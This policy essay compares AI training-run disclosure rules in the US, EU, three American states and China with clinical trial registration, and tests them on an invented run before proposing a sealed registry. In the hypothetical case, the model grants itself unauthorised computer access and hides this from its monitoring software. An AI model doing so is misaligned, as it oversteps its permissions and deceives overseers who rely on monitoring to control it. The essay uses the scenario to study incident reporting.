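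AI developers keep most of their training methods as trade secrets. A rival that learns a method can usually use it the next day, and the developer can't take it back. Disclosing a training method would therefore harm an AI developer more than disclosing a molecule harms a drug company.

Copying is also faster in AI than in drug development. In a 90-day training run, a rival that learned the full method two weeks after the start could finish on the same day by using about 18 percent more chips, if training speed rises in proportion. Drazen's reply to Breier works for drugs because spending more can't make a patient's disease run its course faster. A notice giving only the date and compute of a run would reveal the developer's competitive position, though not its method.

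The start of a clinical trial is easy to define, and it is hard to hide because the first patient, the hospital and an ethics committee all know about it. An AI developer can start a training run, stop it, change the data and continue from an earlier version, and its staff and suppliers may be the only people who notice. A law could use the first day of the main run as the trigger for disclosure, but it would need to define the main run and give a regulator access to computing records.

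Trial registration also serves purposes that competitive concerns can't easily outweigh. Volunteers accept a risk partly to add to medical knowledge, and a sponsor that hides the results wastes their contribution and may expose others to the same harm. People whom an unreleased AI model could endanger haven't volunteered, which gives them a strong claim to protection, but a regulator can protect them without publishing the size of a training run. Doctors, however, need trial results to choose treatments, so it isn't enough for only a regulator to see them.

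### Sealed registration for AI

A trial registry publishes a trial's existence but may withhold some details. An AI registry would have to withhold even the existence and date of a very large training run, because competitors could use them to judge the developer's lead. The regulator could give each run a code number, like a drug's serial number, and keep the entry sealed.

The AI equivalent of a trial's primary outcome would be the most useful thing to register. Before training, a developer would state which dangerous capabilities it planned to test for, which tests it would use and what scores would make it add safeguards. Once the entry became public, readers could see whether the developer had dropped a test or moved a threshold after seeing the results. Anthropic's rewording of its CB-2 level shows why this matters. A developer that used the same testing plan for every model could publish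 it from the start without revealing when any run began.

Sealed entries need a fixed release date. The American rule on devices has none, so the public may never learn about trials of a device that failed. The 2016 rule on results is better because its two-year limit applies whether or not the product succeeds. The delay has to be much shorter for AI. Krleža-Jerić put the time from an idea for a trial to an available treatment at 10 to 15 years, so the longest American delay, three years, is 20 to 30 percent of that time. For a one-year AI project, the same share would be about two and a half to three and a half months.

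A developer that wants more time before disclosing should have to certify why. The American certification requires only a statement that the sponsor is still developing the product, which is too easy to make. An AI law could require a senior officer to name the specific fields, explain how a rival would use them and sign the request, and the extension would end automatically. The regulator could publish how many extensions it had granted across the industry, which would make it possible to check how often they are used, as Rockhold and Krall suggested.

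Under the American results rule, the sponsor must submit the results when the delay ends, and the *Lancet* study found that more than a third of the trials had no reported results. With a sealed entry, the regulator already has the information and can publish it on the due date, so a developer can't keep it secret by doing nothing.

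## One training run followed through each regime

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue decides on 11 January 2027 to train a new model. The company, the model and all the dates are invented to show what each set of rules would require in the same case.

Training starts on 1 March and uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP a day for 100 days. The run reaches the European threshold of 10^25 on its second day and the American threshold of 10^26 on 20 March. It ends on 8 June at 5 × 10^26. The developer finishes assessing the risks of internal use on 28 June and begins using the model internally on 1 July. On 10 August the model gives itself access to computers it isn't allowed to use and hides this from the software that monitors it. Staff have good reason to believe this has happened that same day, and they confirm it on 20 August. Nobody is injured. The developer releases the model on 1 October.

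The developer has already trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, so it has a published safety framework. It has staff in California, New York and Illinois, and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. It plans to sell the new model in Europe and offer a public chatbot in China through a subsidiary. For this example, we treat the US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal as if it were in force and assume the department sends its questions a week after each notice.

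### What the developer reports, and when

| Regime | Date in 2027 | Report | Legal uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal | 15 January | It plans a run above 10^26 | Whether it must also report a rented computing cluster |
| US proposal | 21 February | Answers on the plans, security, ownership of the weights and safety tests | How much detail the questions would demand |
| US proposal | 15 April, with answers by 22 May | The run is under way | None that affects the date |
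| US proposal | 15 July | The run has ended, or nothing to report | Whether a notice covers the quarter just ended |
| EU | 25 January | Expected compute of 5 × 10^26, and how it reached that figure | 16 March, if the clock starts only when the run reaches 10^25 |
| EU | 15 August | The incident | Whether it counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, and whether the duty covers an unreleased model |
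| EU | 1 October | Confidential model report; public summary of training data | The full model report can follow by 22 October if the developer acted in good faith |
| California | 30 June | Summary of the internal-use assessment | When each three-month period begins |
| California | 25 August | The incident | 4 September, if only confirmation counts as discovery |
| California | 1 October | Public release report | How detailed the risk summaries must be |
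| New York | 1 January | Registration, with the company's main owners | None that affects the date |
| New York | 30 July | Summary of the internal-use assessment | Whether a June assessment of use starting in July belongs to that quarter |
| New York | 13 August | The incident | Whether the law covers the model before its release in New York |
| New York | 1 October | Public release report | How detailed the risk summaries must be |
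| Illinois | 1 January | Registration, with the company's main owners | Which further details the state may demand |
| Illinois | 30 June | Summary of the internal-use assessment | When each three-month period begins |
| Illinois | 13 August | The incident, to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General | Whether the law covers the model before its release in Illinois |
| Illinois | 1 October | Public release report, with machine-readable summaries | Whether it owes the risk summaries before 2028 |
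| China | 15 June | Self-assessment, blocked keywords, test questions and accounts for official testing | Whether approval comes by 1 October, since it usually takes two to five months |
| China | About 20 October | Entry in the algorithm registry, which most companies file earlier | Whether general cybersecurity rules also require a report of the incident |

Under the text of the American proposal (Federal Register, 2024), developers would report activities planned for the six months after each notice. According to the accompanying explanation, reports would also cover the quarter just ended. If only the text counts, the developer could answer on 15 July that it had nothing to report. The department sends questions only after a notice of activity, so it might never ask how the finished model performed in safety tests. If the explanation counts, the developer's answers to those questions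 would be due by 21 August, and a general question about safety would probably lead it to disclose the incident.

If the developer owned its computing cluster, it would probably have to report that too. To perform 5 × 10^24 operations a day, it would need about 117,000 H100 chips running at half their peak speed. Their combined peak is about 1.2 × 10^20 operations a second, just above the proposal's reporting threshold of 10^20. The proposal covers "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster, which may not include renting one.

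The European date depends on when the developer knew that the model would pass 10^25 FLOP. A company that had reserved enough chips for fifty times that amount would struggle to claim it didn't know in January. It might argue that it hadn't yet decided to sell the model in Europe, which could matter because most of the EU's duties apply to models on the market.

The date of the internal-use assessment matters even more in the American states. If the developer had finished it on 2 July instead of 28 June, the first summaries would be due on 30 September in California and Illinois, and on 30 October in New York. New York would then receive its first information about the model's internal use four weeks after release instead of two months before.

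This kind of deception is reportable only if the incident showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, which the developer also decides. If the developer decided that it did not, no state would receive a report. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes California's and New York's definitions of catastrophic risk as identical, and Illinois uses the same one, so the developer would probably reach the same conclusion for all three states.

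The developer could also object that New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. The model was still unreleased in August, and if only employees in California had used it, New York would have a weak claim to a report.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a published framework only from 2028, but its section on release reports has no start date of its own. Those reports must summarize assessments made under the framework, so a developer without a framework could say in 2027 that it had nothing to summarize. The developer in the example already has a framework for California, so it would probably publish one report for all three states.

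### What the authorities and a rival know

The table assumes that nothing leaks, and leaves out what a rival could learn from data centres, job advertisements or former employees.

| Reader | 1 April | 1 August | 2 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | The developer planned to train a model above 10^26 in March, and how it protects the run | Also that the run was still under way in April, and perhaps that it has ended | Perhaps also safety test results and the incident |
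| European Commission | The planned compute, 5 × 10^26 | Nothing more | Also a full or interim report on the model and its risks |
| State offices in California, New York and Illinois | Nothing about this run | A summary of the risks of internal use | Also the incident and the release report |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Nothing | The self-assessment and the model's answers in official tests | Also the public launch |
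| A rival, if the Commission lists models promptly | A model above 10^25 is in training or soon will be | Nothing more | Also the release report, the summary of training data and the model itself |
| A rival, if the Commission lists models at release | Nothing | Nothing | The release report, the summary of training data and the model itself |

On 1 August no authority knows all the facts about the run. The Commission knows how large it was but may not know that employees are using the model, while the state offices know about the internal use but not the compute. Chinese officials have questioned the model themselves, mostly about content. Even on 2 October, none of the reports has revealed the compute, the training dates or the incident to a rival.

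If this were the developer's first model above 10^26, the developer would reveal more. It would need to register in New York before training there. Its name on the state's public list would hint at a very large run, and so would its first safety framework. Illinois's engrossed bill, an earlier text than the enacted law, provides for a similar list.

### In a close, decisive and hostile race

The European list is the only public report that could tell rivals about this run long before release. If the Commission took four weeks to add the model, the entry would appear on 22 February, a week before training began and 221 days before release. A rival could work out that the developer had learned at some point since 11 January that the model would pass 10^25, but could not tell from the entry that the run would be fifty times that size.

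Armstrong and colleagues' model shows why a warning like this could be dangerous. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, a leader at 1.5 that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of 0.75. If both teams learn that the second is at 1.4, the leader chooses 0.1. If they learn that the second is at 0.5, the leader chooses complete safety.

A list entry reveals much less than an exact position, so its effect would be smaller. But a rival about to train a similar model would learn that the two companies were close, and would have seven months to cut its own testing short. Listing the model only at release would avoid this, and the public would lose little, because an entry alone doesn't describe the model's risks.

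On 2 October the release reports change little in this race, because competitors can test everything except the capabilities that the model's safeguards block.

### In a race whose developers are trying to pace

Suppose the leading developers have agreed not to use more than 2 × 10^26 FLOP on any model before 2028. The run breaks this limit on 9 April. The European list can't show the breach, because a model that kept to the agreement could also be above 10^25 FLOP.

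Rivals couldn't test the model until 1 October, 175 days after the breach. Even then, they could only suspect that the developer had used too much compute, since the release report doesn't include the amount used. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, if safety research advances at half the speed of unrestrained development, a breach hidden for 175 days gives the cheating firm a lead of about 88 days of full-speed work. Internal use from July could make the real lead larger.

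The Commission had known about the developer's plan for a run of 5 × 10^26 since 25 January, 74 days before the developer broke the limit. Its duty of confidentiality would keep it from giving that figure to rivals. The early list entry would therefore alarm competitors in a hostile race and be almost useless to developers trying to hold back.

### A redesigned rule

A better rule would require the developer to register the run with one regulator two weeks before training, in a sealed entry. The entry would contain the planned dates and compute, and a testing plan that serves the same role as a clinical trial's primary outcome. The testing plan would become public when the developer released the model. Every 1 March and 1 September, the regulator would unseal the rest of every entry at least a year old, whether or not the model had been released.

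Even a year later, the developer should publish the run's compute as a band. A rival who assumed that compute grows four- to sixfold a year could use the exact figure to estimate that the developer's current runs use between 2 × 10^27 and 3 × 10^27 operations. With a band of 10^26 to 10^27, the estimate would run from 4 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^27, so its upper end would be 15 times its lower end instead of 1.5 times.

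The developer would also have four business days to tell the regulator, in confidence, about material changes, such as a model reaching a dangerous capability level or a large change to the planned compute. It would send its internal-use assessment before extensive internal use began, so the timing wouldn't depend on when a quarter ended. It would still report a critical incident within 72 hours of forming a reasonable belief that one had occurred.

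An evaluator embedded in the company would check the filings against the company's computing records and test results. If the developers had agreed on a limit, the evaluator would state on the first day of each month whether the company was keeping to it. Without an agreement, the evaluator would report to the regulator and publish only its findings on safety practices, leaving out capabilities.

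The next version of the case is the same, except that a test on 1 June shows that the nearly finished model has reached the developer's own threshold for dangerous cyber abilities.

| Date | Regulator and evaluator know | A rival knows, without a pacing agreement | A rival knows, with an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2027 | Planned dates, compute and tests, since 15 February | Nothing | The evaluator hasn't confirmed compliance |
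| 1 August 2027 | Also the 1 June result, since 7 June, and the internal-use assessment, since 30 June | Nothing | The evaluator still hasn't confirmed compliance |
| 2 October 2027 | Also the incident, since 13 August | The model, the release report, the testing plan and a warning about the monitoring flaw | The same, and that compliance remains unconfirmed |
| 1 March 2028 | The same | Also the compute band and training dates | The same |

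Under current state laws, no office would have a clear right to the 1 June result until the developer assessed internal use or released the model. Under the redesigned rule, the regulator would have the result on 7 June, more than three weeks before internal use began, and could ask for stronger monitoring in time to affect what happened in August.

The pacing case improves the most. Because the registered compute is above the agreed limit, the evaluator would refuse to confirm compliance on 1 March, before the developer had done anything its rivals needed to match. If the developer had registered a false figure, the evaluator should find the breach in the computing records by 1 May. Rivals would then have waited 22 days instead of 175, and the cheating firm's lead in the model would shrink from 88 days to 11.

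A leak from the regulator or an evaluator could start the hostile race the redesign was meant to prevent. Rivals would also learn from the warning about the monitoring flaw that a company had a model able to deceive its monitors, even if the regulator didn't name the company. That disclosure is probably worth accepting, since other developers could be using the same monitoring methods.

Small fines might also tempt a developer to stay silent. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the National Law Review guide. If the new model would raise this developer's revenue by a fifth, each day on the market would add about $1.1 million in revenue. The maximum first fine would therefore cost about as much as a one-day delay. A fine set as a share of revenue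 would be harder to treat as a business expense.

Authorities could adopt some of this without new legislation. The Commission could start listing models at release. Illinois may have the most room to do so, because its registration statement must contain "all the information required by the Agency". The agency could try to require planned compute on that form, and would then receive updates too, because a developer has to renew the statement after a material change. But the act also lists what the statement must identify, and a court might read that list as complete.

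Illinois would also need to protect the information. The act exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and unredacted audit reports from freedom-of-information requests, but not registration statements. A rival could therefore obtain those statements on request unless another exemption applied. Lawmakers would do better to add a sealed section to the form.

### Checking a draft law

Someone judging a draft can put an invented run through it, as above, and ask:

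- If an assessment or a decision moves by a few days, does any report move by months?
- When does the first public sign of a training run appear, and is the model already on sale by then?
- Does any authority learn the planned compute before training begins?
- Can a developer avoid a report by not carrying out an assessment?
- Does an incident deadline run from a reasonable belief or only from confirmation?
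- Can a reader calculate a withheld figure from the rest of the form, or from a report in another jurisdiction?
- Does every sealed field open on a known date, even if the developer never releases the model?
- Do other developers hear about a shared flaw quickly, without learning the model's size or scores?
- If developers agree to slow down, can someone with access tell the others whether each is complying?
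- Would breaking the rule cost a developer more than it gained by staying silent?
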